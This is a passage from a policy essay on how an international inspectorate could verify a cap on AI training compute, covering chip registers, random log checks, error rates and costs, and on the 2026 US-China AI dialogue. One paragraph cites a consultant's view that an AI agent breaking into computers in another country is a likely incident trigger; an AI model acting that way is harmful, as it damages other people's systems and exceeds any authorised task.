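|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has anyone used more than 10²⁷ operations to train one model? | The GSE, which left political judgments to governments | A model below the limit is dangerous |
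| Instruments | A register of chips, activity logs, random checks and electricity records | The IAEA's accounting for declared uranium | Owners hide chips or falsify logs |
| Threshold | A technical committee revises it every year | The protocols to the European air pollution treaty | A government blocks the revision |
| Error rates | Governments agree on them beforehand | The dispute over Soviet yields, in which they hadn't | Field trials show that the rates are unattainable |
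| Staff | About 200 people, including 50 AI engineers, from both countries and others | The mutual inspections at Votkinsk and in Utah | Engineers prefer to work for developers |
| Funding | A yearly fee on every registered chip | The Federal Reserve, which pays its own costs | A government tells its companies to stop paying |
| Judgment | The body publishes its estimate, and governments decide what to do | The CTBTO | Governments do nothing |

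The question needs a careful definition of "one model". Otherwise, a developer could do five runs of 4 × 10²⁶ operations, each starting from the previous run's model, and claim that none exceeded the limit. The count should include every earlier run that contributed to the final model.

Inspectors can detect a large forbidden run by checking surprisingly few chips at random. Suppose a country has declared 10 million chips, and a developer secretly uses 320,000 of them (3.2 percent) for a forbidden run. A chip picked at random then has a 96.8 percent chance of not being involved. If inspectors check the logs of 93 random chips, the chance that they miss the run is 0.968⁹³, or about 5 percent. This assumes that they can choose any chip, that its log is honest, and that they can recognize part of a forbidden run when they see it. If they recognized it only half the time, they would need to check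 186 chips for the same chance of detecting the run.

The inspectorate could adapt the rule that American power plants follow for missing data. If a chip's log had a gap, the inspectorate would assume that the chip had spent the missing time on the largest run at that site, so a developer would gain nothing by switching the log off.

Error rates depend on how precisely inspectors can measure a run once they have found it. An accusation between two nuclear powers would be serious, so suppose they agree that a run of exactly 10²⁷ operations should have only a 1 percent chance of being measured above the cutoff.

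| Uncertainty of the estimate | Cutoff | Chance of catching a run of twice the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 (perhaps from electricity alone) | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 36% |
| Factor of 1.3 (perhaps from calibrated logs) | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | Over 99% |

Only trials could show whether inspectors can reach a factor of 1.3.

The staff would cost about $45 million a year if the engineers earned $500,000 each and the others $130,000. With a total budget as large as the CTBTO's and 20 million registered chips, the fee would be about $7 per chip. These chips cost thousands of dollars or more, so companies would hardly notice the fee. The body should keep a year's budget in reserve in case one government stops the payments.

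**Judgment** would work slightly differently than it does at the CTBTO. The inspectorate would publish its estimate, the margin of error and whether the estimate exceeded the agreed cutoff. It wouldn't say whether the developer meant to break the rule or what the punishment should be. An estimate above the cutoff would automatically trigger a further inspection, without the council vote that the nuclear test ban requires.

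The register is the weakest part, because random checks can't detect undeclared chips. A government that can wait a year needs only about 80,000 chips for a forbidden run, rather than 320,000, and 80,000 is less than 1 percent of 10 million. The register would therefore have to cover more than 99 percent of chips, including smuggled ones and those China makes itself. Iraq exploited the same weakness in nuclear inspections.

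A secret site of that size would draw about 110 megawatts, less than many aluminum smelters do. Suppose analysts watch 5,000 large users of electricity and wrongly suspect 1 percent of them each year. Inspectors would then visit 50 legitimate sites a year to find perhaps one secret site. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so the number of visits is manageable. But some of those sites would be military bases, which governments would be least willing to open.

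The problem gets worse with time. If better methods keep reducing the operations needed by two-thirds a year, after two years a government could train an equally capable model over a year-long run with about 9,000 chips and 12 megawatts, roughly the power an ordinary factory might use. The committee could lower the limit to match, but inspectors would struggle to find a secret run that small. This design could therefore work for a few years but not permanently, which may still be worth having if governments use the time to develop something better.

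### The talks between Washington and Beijing

No government has proposed such a body. The closest opening for one is a dialogue on AI that the United States and China began in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round.

Later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence.

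Neither announcement defines an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The United States has no national requirement that companies report such incidents, so its government might learn about one from the news.

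Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

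A rule requiring human control of AI weapons would be very hard to verify. The Oxford report singles out AI in mobile devices such as weapons as an area where detailed rules face severe political obstacles. An inspector could see that a drone has a button for a human to press, but she couldn't tell whether the officer who presses it ever overrides the machine. A limit on training is more intrusive, but inspectors could verify it far better.

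Trump has ruled out anything like a global regulator. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen meeting, three days after his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Burnham hopes to secure a wider AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester next November, but enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* points out that he will need American and Chinese approval.

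The US and Chinese governments scheduled the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They again prepared for it within their trade talks, which gives both sides a regular reason to meet but also means a quarrel about tariffs could end the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

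Bessent had said earlier in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is a modest aim, but the Group of Scientific Experts also began without any agreement to stop nuclear testing. The two governments could give a small technical group a standing mandate and have it start with a task that doesn't involve accusing anyone. For example, American and Chinese testers could separately evaluate the same openly available model from a third country, compare their scores and work out why they differ. Trial inspections of data centers could come later.
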